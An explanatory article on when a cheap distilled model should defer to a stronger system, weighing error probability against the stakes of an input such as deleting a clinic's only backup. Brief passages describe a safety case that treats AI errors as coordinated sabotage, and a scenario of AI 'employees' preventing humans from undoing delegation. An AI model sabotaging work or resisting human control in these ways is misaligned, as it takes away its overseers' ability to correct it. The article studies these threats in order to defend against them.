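# Recognizing high-stakes inputs when a model is confident

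## Distillation, deferral and the low-stakes assumption

Many AI services use a cheap, fast model for most requests and a slower, more expensive one for the rest. Under a common rule, the cheap model answers when it is confident and passes the request on when it is not. Suppose an office assistant works this way, and an employee asks it whether a certain rook endgame in chess is a forced win. The question is hard and the cheap model will probably get it wrong, but a wrong answer would do little harm. Then an administrator who wants to free some disk space asks the assistant to delete a folder named "backup_old", which holds the only copy of a clinic's patient records. The command takes one line and the cheap model has seen thousands like it, so it is confident. The rule therefore passes the chess question to the slower model and leaves the deletion to the cheap one.

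In this section, the student is the fast model, and the stronger system is the slow one, which may include people. The student escalates an input when it passes it to the stronger system instead of answering. The student's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and a high estimate may be accurate over thousands of ordinary deletions. The stakes of an input are a separate quantity, roughly the difference between the best and worst responses the student might give.

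### How a student comes to imitate a stronger system

Iterated amplification gives one detailed account of where such a pair comes from. It is a training scheme for tasks that no single person can demonstrate or grade, such as managing the security of a large computer network. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a human expert H and a model X. H takes a question, picks out useful subquestions, sends each to a copy of X, and composes a reply from the answers. H and the copies together form the amplified system. In the second half of the cycle, called distillation, X learns by supervised learning to predict the amplified system's replies in a single step.

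At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and X learns only what H can do alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can manage slightly harder ones by splitting them into simple pieces. X then learns to answer those too, so it is always learning from a team, H with X's help, that is modestly smarter than X alone. In one of the paper's five toy tasks, X sees a shuffling of 64 items and must say where an item ends up after the shuffling is repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 repetitions splits into two about 32, each of those into two about 16, and so on. On all five tasks X learned almost as fast as a model with access to the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real-world questions this way.

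The precedent was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network learned to predict the moves that a computationally intensive search would choose. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, applies the idea to a personal assistant: one copy of the model schedules the team meeting, another orders lunch, a third balances the budget, and a human combines the results. The team makes much better decisions than a single copy but takes much more time and money to run, which is the reason for distilling it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version that relies on imitation alone "imitative amplification". Work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors still refers to the scheme; *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it among the ways to break hard evaluation problems into parts that humans can check.

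*My understanding of Paul Christiano's iterated amplification AI safety research agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) describes the distilled model as faster and slightly weaker than the process it copies. Where it is weaker depends on the training questions, since, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the distribution of those questions determines how the model allocates its capacity. A distilled model that minimizes its average imitation error will devote that capacity to common questions, and it can be badly wrong about a rare kind of request without raising the average much. The stronger system is still available after training, though it is as slow as before, so a designer can let the distilled model answer what it imitates well and escalate the rest.

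### The low-stakes setting

How carefully a system must choose what to escalate depends on how much harm one bad answer can do. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) focuses on low-stakes situations, which it defines as those where no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This strong condition requires, among other things, that all the AI systems in the world, taken together, cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

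Alignment researchers commonly divide their problem into finding a good training objective ("outer alignment") and making sure the model robustly pursues it ("inner alignment"). He found both terms too loose to work with, so he defined the low-stakes setting, in which the main remaining difficulty was meant to be finding a good objective.

In the formal version, a model receives a sequence of T inputs and gives an output to each, so T is the number of decisions. Write Uₜ(y) for the expected utility of giving output y at step t and then behaving as an aligned model would, that is, as people intend, at every later step. The deletion of the patient records thus counts in full at the step where it happens, however long it takes anyone to notice. Two more symbols complete the set-up:

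- ρ is an upper bound on the difference in Uₜ between any two outputs the model might give at any one step.
- k is the retraining delay: the model that decides at step t + k has had time to learn from all data up to step t.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where the O omits a constant factor. Here ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it.

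Christiano's argument that this goal is within reach assumes a perfect objective, meaning that training can use Uₜ itself, and it takes k = 1 for simplicity. Let yₜ be the output the model actually gives and aₜ the one an aligned model would have given. Since Uₜ already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, the value of the actual output at one step equals the value of the aligned output at the next:

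Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ)

When the per-step losses Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of being aligned from the start minus the utility the system obtained. This shortfall, which learning theorists call regret, is therefore a sum of one-step losses, none larger than ρ, and training can work on those directly. If the loss functions are convex (bowl-shaped) and the model used for comparison is fixed, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model a little after each batch of data, keeps such a sum within a multiple of ρ√T.

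Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the bound is a target supported by a plausible argument but not a proof. Christiano replies that when gradient descent misses the best model, it handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method must in any case explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find. He also grants that nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, since some consequences take years to appear, so he aims only to do as well as the aligned model in expectation.

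The argument does not require future inputs to resemble past ones. Distribution shift, a change in the kind of input a system receives, ordinarily threatens any model trained on old data. In the low-stakes setting, the model does badly on the new inputs for a while, the objective scores those outputs poorly, and retraining corrects the model. With a delay of k steps, the first correction arrives after damage of at most about ρk. The objective, rather than the model, therefore has to generalize, because it must score outputs correctly on inputs that nobody foresaw. This kind of guarantee also only compares the model with the best one that training could have found. If no student of a given size can imitate the stronger system on the new inputs, more retraining will not help, and those inputs must still be deferred to the stronger system.

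### What the bound allows

Suppose ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000, and each decision is worth one unit when the system handles it well. Ignoring the hidden constant, the bound on total loss is about 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units out of a million, or 1%. The bound per decision is ρk/√T, so it shrinks the longer the system runs. If ρ is instead 100,000, the bound on total loss grows to a billion units. This is a thousand times the value of all the decisions together, so a system that lost all of that value would still satisfy the bound.

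| ρ | Bound on the loss over 1,000,000 decisions | Loss as a share of total value | Decisions needed before the bound falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10 billion |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times the total | 10,000 trillion |

The last column grows with the square of ρ, so waiting does not solve the problem when stakes are high. Because ρ is a maximum, the bottom row applies if just one decision in a million puts 100,000 units at risk, even if each of the others puts less than one unit at risk.

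An imperfect objective raises the bound. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for a share ε′ of mistakes that training leaves in place, and the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). With ρ = 1 and ε′ = 1%, the new term adds another 10,000 units to the first row of the table. The term grows in proportion to T, so its average does not fall over a longer run. With ρ = 100,000, ε′ would have to be below one in 100,000 for this term alone to be less than the total value at stake.

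### Small decisions can still add up

A situation can have a low ρ and still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if humans could not understand the pieces. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described something similar as his default expectation of how things go wrong. Humans understand less and less of what is going on, like a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything. The bound is consistent with this because its proof assumed an objective that identifies each harmful piece as harmful. If humans supply the objective and cannot see what is wrong with a piece, retraining will not remove it.

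Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, designed a hypothetical deployment around the low-stakes assumption and had to deal with this kind of accumulation. Their research agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, then sends out a paper, and the operators reset the datacentre. As a worst case, they assume that every error that gets past training is part of a coordinated plan. They then argue that sabotage would need more bad actions than the agent can fit between resets at its error rate. The paper gets extra scrutiny because it is the one output with a large effect on the outside world. A checker model assesses it in repeated debates, in which AI systems argue for and against its claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

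### Whether low stakes make a clean subproblem

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, liked the low-stakes assumption when the post appeared but doubted that it was especially clean. He thought it amounted to setting distribution shift aside for now, and that other assumptions would divide the problem just as cleanly, such as assuming that the AI system is trying to optimize the true reward function.

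Christiano objected that the alternative has no clear meaning. A reward function learned from examples may extend to new situations in several reasonable ways, and it is unclear which one the system is supposed to be trying to follow. Shah answered that he meant a reward function that assigns a value to every possible state of the world, which leaves only one correct extension. That raised the question of what form those states take and how anyone would write such a function down. Christiano was also wary of assuming that the system optimizes perfectly, because that would make methods that need impossible amounts of data look good.

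Shah and Christiano came closest to agreeing on a point that Shah had raised. Low stakes are a property of the environment, whereas "the system is trying to do the right thing" is a property of the system the researcher has to produce. An assumption about that system is easy to exploit, but the low-stakes assumption does not excuse a training method that creates high stakes of its own. Christiano admitted that the utilities in his definition depend partly on the training procedure, so some room for cheating remains. Shah revised his published opinion to put the environment point first. He also kept a further reason, that the assumption requires only a reward function good enough on the examples the system actually trains on.

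The point about the environment seems right, and it means an operator can lower the stakes without changing the model, for example by keeping a second copy of the patient records.

### What remains

Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into the low-stakes case and handling catastrophes. He began with the first because he could define it and did not quite know how to formulate the second. Daniel Ziegler, who led a team working on the second at Redwood Research, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that even perfect oversight may be too expensive to run on every decision after deployment, so a cheaper trained system has to be right every time, or very nearly. Buhl and colleagues concede that two of the four main claims in their safety case fail once a few errors can cause great harm, and that the low-stakes claim probably will not hold for the most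 dangerous systems.

Average loss is the wrong measure for this half of the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score a learner by multiplying together its chances of avoiding irreparable harm at each step. A learner with a 99.999% chance at every step has a tiny average loss but only about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps. The learner can ask a mentor for help, and they prove that in general it must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, both the rate of questions and the total added risk can go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects.

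These results support handing inputs back, but the learner's rule for asking ignores stakes. The learner gets information about the chance of catastrophe only from the mentor's example, and it relies on the assumption that what was safe for a similar input is probably safe for this one. The folder named "backup_old" is similar to thousands of harmless folders. A description of the inputs that recorded whether other copies exist might set it far apart from them, but a student that sees only the command does not have that description.

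Suppose a student could nonetheless identify every input with a large range of outcomes and escalate it, and the stronger system handled those inputs correctly. The first row of the table would then apply again, with ρ = 1 and a loss of about 1%. Missing a single such input could add 100,000 units of loss, ten times the entire 1% loss.

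## What makes an input high-stakes

The stakes of an input are the difference in value between the best and the worst response the student might give to it. Write x for the input, y for a response and U(x, y) for the expected utility of giving that response. The stakes are then

S(x) = max U(x, y) − min U(x, y),

where the maximum and the minimum both run over the responses open to the student. If a right answer to the chess question is worth 1 unit and a wrong one nothing, the stakes of that question are 1. When the administrator asks for "backup_old" to go, the best response is to ask whether another copy exists, which costs next to nothing, and the worst destroys records worth, say, 100,000 units. The stakes are therefore about 100,000.

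S(x) is Christiano's ρ for a single input, so the smallest ρ that holds across a stretch of work is the largest S(x) in it. This is true only if U, like his Uₜ, is defined on the assumption that the system behaves as people intend at every later step.

An input can have low stakes even in a disaster. If the drive has failed and the records are gone, no response makes much difference. The stakes also depend on which responses are counted. A student with permission to delete files could in principle answer the chess question by wiping the drive, so if every possible response counts, every input is dangerous. Leaving out responses the student seems unlikely to give avoids this, but the measure then depends on a forecast of the student's behaviour, which may be wrong. It's safer to take away file access while the student answers chess questions. The same words from a user can also have very different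 stakes in different deployments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents working in settings that range from email triage to cyber espionage.

### State importance and the advice budget

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, used nearly the same formula to decide when a teacher should step in. Such a program often keeps a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, defined the importance of a state as

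I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

taken over the available actions. If every action has the same Q-value, the choice does not matter.

Torrey and Taylor took this measure, the difference between Q-values, from Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse had used it to approximate the learner's confidence, since a learner whose Q-values are far apart clearly prefers one action. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the Q-values of a teacher that had finished learning, and argued that there it indicated importance better than it indicated confidence.

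In one study, a teacher watched a student practise and could tell it the right move only a fixed number of times. The limit was 1,000 pieces of advice in the arcade game Pac-Man, about half the moves in one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One teacher gave its advice from the first move, and another saved it for states above an importance threshold. A third gave advice only in those states, and only after the student had announced a wrong move.

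In Pac-Man, saving advice for important states helped slightly more than giving it early, though the difference was not statistically significant in two of the six pairings of teacher and student. Saving advice for mistakes in important states helped more. A fourth teacher had to guess the student's next move, and in some pairings it did about as well as the teacher that waited for mistakes, while guessing correctly about 80% of the time. These results slightly overstate the benefit of the importance rule, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best.

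These teachers had to look at every state. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examined whether a Pac-Man student could decide when to ask for the teacher's attention. One student computed I(s) from its own partly learned Q-values and asked for attention when I(s) was large. A second treated a small I(s) as a sign of uncertainty and asked then, while a third asked when a state looked unfamiliar.

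When the student alone chose when to call for the teacher's attention, none of these rules clearly beat the others. Students did much better with a teacher that watched constantly and corrected mistakes in important states, averaging 3,056 points after 200 games, against 2,688 under the next best rule. However, that teacher had to examine about 72,400 states. Amir and colleagues combined the two approaches, so that the student called for attention and the teacher checked whether the state was important. When the student used its importance rule to decide when to call, scores were about the same as with constant watching, and the teacher examined about 64,700 states, 11% fewer.

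The student raised many false alarms but missed few important states. It asked about half the time, which makes it easier to miss few, but a student that asked at random at the same rate learned less and took up more of the teacher's attention. Students that asked when uncertain or in unfamiliar states did worse than the one that asked at random, because those rules rarely picked out important states. This is some evidence that escalation by confidence can fail even in a simple game, though it comes from only one game, in which a student that loses can start again. Amir and colleagues expect the importance rule to do poorly where unrecoverable mistakes are rare, as when a robot maps new territory and can immediately reverse each move. In such settings, they would have the student ask when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar state.

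### The input, the action and the series

The administrator's request to delete "backup_old" is a high-stakes input however the student responds. A stakes classifier, a model that judges from the input whether an error could be catastrophic, should flag it even if the student responds well.

The student's response is an action, which might be asking about other copies, moving the folder to another drive or deleting it permanently. Only the deletion is a catastrophe. A catastrophe detector evaluates the action the student proposes, so it can allow the question and the move. The classifier can run before the student proposes an action, but the detector can't.

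Suppose the folder holds 100,000 patient records worth one unit each, and the administrator asks the student, one file at a time, to remove records that look like duplicates. Each request has stakes of 1, the same as the chess question. If the student wrongly deletes a record every time, the clinic ends up as badly off as it would have been after the single command. A judge who sees only one request or deletion at a time has no reason to stop any of them, because the harm is large only in total.

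Some series do end in a single high-stakes step. Suppose the clinic has thirty copies of the folder and the student deletes them one by one. Christiano's utility assumes proper behaviour afterwards, and a well-behaved assistant would keep the last copy, so the early deletions have low stakes and the thirtieth accounts for nearly all 100,000 units. A researcher's online note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, describes a similar case in which 100 preconditions, each harmless alone, together cause a catastrophe. It suggests counting each precondition as a harm itself. Christiano's definition already does so to the extent that meeting a precondition makes the catastrophe harder to avert. For example, if the last copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a disk failure, deleting the second-to-last copy lowers expected utility by about 1,000 units.

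### Reversibility, delay and scale

If a clinic loses its records but has a spare copy, it can restore them with an hour's work. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) makes this effect of recovery precise for imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the learner departs from the expert on a share ε of the states it reaches, and let u be the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over from the next step. Over T steps, the learner's total harm then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

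Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this worst one-step loss the recoverability parameter, u. It is similar to ρ, but compares each action only with the expert's choice, not with every alternative. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant, but it can be as large as T if a mistake can never be repaired and so spoils every remaining step.

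*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes in small constructed problems. In a task with 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and a cost of at most one unit per step, a learner that can query the expert about its own mistakes has a cost bound of about 10 units, ignoring constants, if the expert needs ten steps to recover. If recovery is impossible, the bound for every method considered rises to about 1,000 units, the maximum possible cost. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) compares the unrecoverable case to a "car crash" that even the expert could not fix. Whether a mistake is recoverable also depends on who acts next. An off-site copy of the records lowers the stakes only if someone who knows about the copy also learns that the folder is gone.

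Delay can lower or raise the stakes. If the system keeps deleted files for thirty days, someone may notice the mistake in time to undo it, and the stakes fall in proportion to how likely that is. But if the harm is permanent at once and takes a long time to show, the mistake can be repeated before anyone notices. The clinic may not open a record until the patient returns a year later. Until then the student gets no correction, and if it makes the same mistake once a day, it will have destroyed 365 folders before anyone retrains it.

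Scale raises the stakes directly when one response affects more people, as when the folder serves forty clinics. It can also make decisions irreversible. Christiano described an extreme case to Filan, in which people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". People could have undone any one of those delegations, but by then the AIs together are more powerful than they are and can stop them from giving the work to anyone else.

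The EU's AI Act includes similar considerations in its criteria for adding kinds of AI system to its high-risk list. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these include the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect many people and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". The Act applies them to whole categories of system, so a harmless chess question and a fatal deletion would get the same classification if they went to the same product.

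### What a perfect gate would achieve

Suppose a gate inspects every input before the student answers and escalates each one whose stakes exceed a chosen threshold τ. If the gate never errs, it leaves the student in a low-stakes setting. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions given by Christiano and by Ross and colleagues, neither of whom states it.

Every input that reaches the student has a spread of at most τ, so the student loses at most τ on any one step. If the stronger system handles every input above the threshold as an aligned model would, those steps add no loss. The total shortfall is then the sum of the student's one-step losses, as described in *low stakes alignment*, and Christiano's bound for a retrained system applies with τ in place of ρ.

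A student that is wrong on a fraction ε of T inputs loses at most τεT, even without retraining. The gate lowers this limit without making the student more accurate.

The error rate must be measured on the inputs that the student and the stronger system encounter when they work together, because each one's responses change what the other receives next. The stronger system must also perform well on the inputs it receives. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) returned to Pac-Man with a limited advice budget and found that choosing a teacher by its average score was not enough, because the variation in its scores relative to that average also mattered.

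### Where the argument breaks

Real gates miss some inputs above the threshold. Suppose one input in 10,000 is above it and the gate misses 1% of those. The expected number of misses is then one over a million inputs and ten over ten million. To keep the expected number at one over ten million inputs, the miss rate has to fall to 0.1%. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves a similar result for imitation learning. Where the expert cannot recover from a mistake, errors on a single state can dominate the total loss. The learner's error rate must therefore shrink as the run gets longer if that loss is to stay proportional to the number of steps.

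Even a gate that stops every input whose possible loss exceeds a threshold can let small losses add up to a large one. With a threshold of 10 units, a loss of 100,000 takes at least 10,000 wrong answers. One student model answering a hundred requests a day would need more than three months to do that much damage, and someone might notice before then. Ten thousand copies could do it in an afternoon. Copies acting at the same time can also make the estimated loss for each action wrong. If thirty copies each delete a different one of thirty backups, each may have checked that the other twenty-nine exist, but all thirty will be gone.

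Small errors can also compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studies tasks where an action is a quantity, such as a steering angle. It argues that in some settings that seem benign, an imitator's worst-case error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Foster and colleagues got more reassuring results in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. After they adjusted the rewards for episode length, their imitators did not fall further behind the expert as episodes got longer. But their main theory assumes that the learner's model class can reproduce the expert's behavior exactly, which is doubtful for a cheap model trained to imitate a much stronger one.

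The gate also requires accurate estimates of what each response would lead to, which seems the hardest condition to meet. A student given only the name "backup_old" may value deleting the folder and keeping it about equally. The spread it computes is then small, so it keeps the input, and the same poor estimates lead it to make the mistake. Amir and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a student in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, the items that let the player eat ghosts. The student did not improve when it then played the full game without advice, because it had already learned to give little weight to the features that signal a nearby pellet. Estimates from the stronger system would help where they are more accurate, but that system would have to examine every input to supply them, which the student is meant to make unnecessary.

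## When to escalate: probability of error times cost of error

The decision to escalate should depend on both the probability of an error and its cost, so a gate based on stakes or confidence alone is not enough. Let p be the probability that the student's answer is wrong, L the cost of that error compared with a right answer, and c the cost of escalating, including computation, staff time and delay. L can't exceed the stakes S(x), because S(x) compares the best response with the worst. If nobody knows which mistake the student would make, S(x) is a cautious substitute for L.

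A student that answers loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. A student that escalates pays c for certain, assuming for now that the stronger system is always right. Escalating is therefore better when

pL > c.

Dividing by L gives p > c/L. If the student's confidence is accurate, it equals 1 − p, so the student should answer only when its confidence is at least

1 − c/L.

The student needs 75% confidence to answer when an error is four times as bad as an escalation, and 99.9% when it is a thousand times as bad. When an error is no worse than an escalation (L ≤ c), the student should answer even if it is sure to be wrong. This applies to the chess question, which has stakes of 1, if c is also 1.

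### Where the rule comes from

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. In his cost model, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes it, a wrong classification has one cost and declining has another, and the system should decline when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the cost of declining. If every error has the same cost, this gives one confidence threshold for all inputs.

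*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) considers costs that differ from one example to the next. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by annoying an honest customer. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds about 23%, but a chance of just over 2% is enough to refuse a $10,000 payment, even though the payment is almost certainly legitimate. In a reply to the question *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan described work with B. Zadrozny on cases where both the probability and the cost are unknown for a new example, so a system has to estimate both.

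Researchers who study language models often write the rule with a penalty λ. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering then has an expected value of (1 − p) − pλ, which is at least zero when the confidence 1 − p is at least λ/(1+λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold this way.

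Elkan's paper shows why the two forms agree: adding the same constant to every outcome never changes which decision is best. Subtract 1 from each payoff, and a right answer is worth 0, abstaining −1 and a wrong answer −(1+λ). Abstaining now costs c = 1 and an error costs L = 1+λ, so

1 − c/L = 1 − 1/(1+λ) = λ/(1+λ).

A penalty of 9, for example, is the same as an error cost of 10, and both require 90% confidence.

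DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when a model with accurate confidence must either carry out its own decision or pass it to a person. In experiments such as those summarized in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), however, models often depart from thresholds they have been told to use.

### Two inputs and one fixed threshold

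Suppose the cost of escalating is c = 1. Input A is a hard question with low stakes, and input B is an easy question on which an error would be disastrous.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error, p | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Cost of an error, L | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss if the student answers, pL | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Student's confidence, 1 − p | 80% | 99.9% |
| Required confidence, 1 − c/L | 50% | 99.9999% |
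| Decision by expected loss | Answer | Escalate |
| Decision by a fixed 90% threshold | Escalate | Answer |

The fixed threshold gets both inputs wrong. It escalates A, taking a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4, and it answers B, accepting an expected loss of 1,000 to avoid a loss of 1. No single threshold gets both right, because the student answers A only if the threshold is at most 80% and escalates B only if it is above 99.9%. A 90% threshold is correct only where the loss from an error is ten times the loss from an escalation.

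### How current systems choose thresholds

A cascade is a sequence of models ordered from cheapest to most expensive. Many cascades use the same threshold for every input. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) estimates the chance that a small model will solve a maths problem and passes the problem to a stronger model if the estimate falls below a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 60%, one pair of models matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. A single cutoff is reasonable there because every wrong answer on the test counts the same.

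Designers usually choose the cutoff by comparing accuracy with cost on labelled examples. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) does this for educational assessment. It also checks that the small model agrees less with human graders on the cases it escalates, and that the large model does better on those cases. With Anthropic's Claude models, the cascade escalated 7% of cases. The small model's agreement with human graders was 0.83 on the cases it kept and 0.21 on those it escalated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

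Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a cheap commercial model that judges answers and returns a probability for each possible verdict. They sent uncertain cases to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers not used to choose the threshold, this cascade escalated 31% and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee. For new kinds of work, Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 examples and choosing the cheapest threshold that keeps the loss of accuracy within two percentage points, with a margin for the small sample. They note that this method sets a tolerance for lost accuracy instead of a cost for each error, and that if error costs were known, the thresholds of Chow and Elkan would apply. The tolerance gives a mistake about patient records the same weight as a mistake about chess.

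Some cascades do penalize errors, but they set the penalty for each model rather than for each input. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model under penalties λ of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 and arranged them in that order. When one abstains, the question passes to the next. On logic puzzles, the sequence reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. However, this order suits input B poorly, because a question that the most cautious model declines goes to models trained to take greater risks.

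*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes newer methods that estimate an error probability for each query and use it to make cost-optimal decisions. It objects that routing policies alone provide no statistical check on whether the errors each stage lets through stay within that stage's allowance. Such a check would still need to weight errors by their consequences to protect the clinic. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue explicitly that a router should weigh the consequence of being wrong as well as its probability. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments on how well a router could estimate consequences.

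### When the stronger system is also wrong

The rule so far assumes a perfect stronger system. Let q be the probability that the stronger system gets the input wrong, and suppose its errors also cost L. Escalating now has an expected cost of c + qL, so it is worthwhile only when

(p − q)L > c.

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) makes an equivalent comparison with different symbols, adding a penalty for each model's chance of failure to the cost of running it. In a cascade, the student has already run, so c is the full cost of the extra call.

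Errors that both systems make count toward both p and q, so they cancel out of p − q. What remains is the probability that escalation turns a wrong answer into a right one, minus the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, call these events rescue and harm, and prove that with a fixed number of escalations, escalating the inputs with the largest difference gives the highest expected accuracy.

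In one paper's comparison of two open models on multiple-choice questions, the smaller model was right 61.8% of the time and the larger one 68.9%. The larger model corrected the smaller on 12.4% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%. It therefore also missed about two-thirds of the questions the smaller model got wrong. If an error costs 10 and an escalation costs 1, escalating prevents an average loss of only 0.71 per question, which is less than it costs, even though the smaller model's expected loss is 3.8. The paper also reports gains from a router trained on the difference between the models, but those figures are inconsistent. At one setting, they imply that the router found corrections on 17% of all questions, although the larger model corrected only 12.4%.

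Shared errors may be most common where the student is confident. Li and colleagues found that on the 2,332 items where JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2. About 50 of these JEV verdicts were wrong by the benchmark's labels, though some of the labels were faulty. Escalating these items to GPT-6 would have corrected at most 2 errors. On a harder set of judgments, where JEV was often unsure, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors.

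A distilled student is likely to share even more errors, since it learned from the stronger system's answers, including the wrong ones. If both see only the name "backup_old", the stronger system may approve the deletion for the same reason the student did. Escalation helps more if the stronger system can look for other copies or ask the administrator.

### Why multiplying by reported confidence fails

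The student has only an estimate of p, and the rule multiplies any mistake in that estimate by L. Suppose it estimates p at one in a million when the true value is one in a hundred, and L is 100,000. The estimated loss is 0.1, so with c = 1 the student answers, even though the true expected loss is 1,000. With L = 2, the same mistake wouldn't change the decision, because the true expected loss would be 0.02, still below c.

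A theorem by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju covers a student that overstates its confidence by a constant amount, which in effect lowers its required confidence by the same amount. If it overstates by one percentage point and L = 2, it will sometimes accept an expected loss of 1.02 to avoid a loss of 1, but if L = 1,000,000, it will accept expected losses of up to about 10,000.

A student can be well calibrated across all its inputs and still be badly overconfident on the high-stakes inputs it keeps. Calibration means, for example, that about 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right. But where L is large, the rule lets the student keep only the inputs with the smallest reported error probabilities. Some of those reports are accurate and others are serious underestimates, and choosing the smallest reports selects a disproportionate share of the underestimates.

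When JEV outputs a probability of 1, its estimated error probability is zero, so the product is zero for any L. Even the highest stakes would not trigger an escalation, although JEV is wrong on 2.2% of those items according to the labels. Li and colleagues also tried a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. On new data, it improved JEV's probabilities on one kind of task and made them worse on two others.

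### A floor on the error rate

A designer can refuse to credit the student with an error probability below some floor f, however confident it is. Write p̂ for the probability the student reports. The rule becomes: escalate when

max(p̂, f) × L > c.

This condition holds in two cases. One is the ordinary case, p̂L > c. The other is fL > c, which is the same as

L > c/f.

The second condition doesn't depend on the student's confidence, so the student escalates every input with L above c/f. For the rest, fL is no more than c, so the floor has no effect and the student follows the ordinary rule.

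With f = 0.001 and c = 1, the student escalates everything with L above 1,000. The input with L = 100,000 now has an assumed loss of at least 100 instead of 0.1, so it goes to the stronger system, as does input B. The student still answers input A. This rule also sets the threshold for the gate on stakes described earlier, at τ = c/f. The designer no longer needs an exact value for L when it is large. The folder could be worth 100,000 units or a million, as long as someone or something recognizes that it is worth more than 1,000.

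The floor reduces the damage from overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. If the student's true error rate is 1%, an input with L = 900 might still get through, with an expected loss of 9. A floor of 0.01 would lower the gate to 100, so that input would be escalated. A sensible floor is the lowest error rate that testing has established for inputs of that kind, and testing can rarely establish very low rates.

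The stronger system's errors raise the threshold for escalating. Replacing p with the floor f in (p − q)L > c gives L > c/(f − q), so with q = 0.0002 the student escalates when L exceeds 1,250 instead of 1,000. If q is as large as f, the floor no longer gives any reason to escalate.

### What the floor costs

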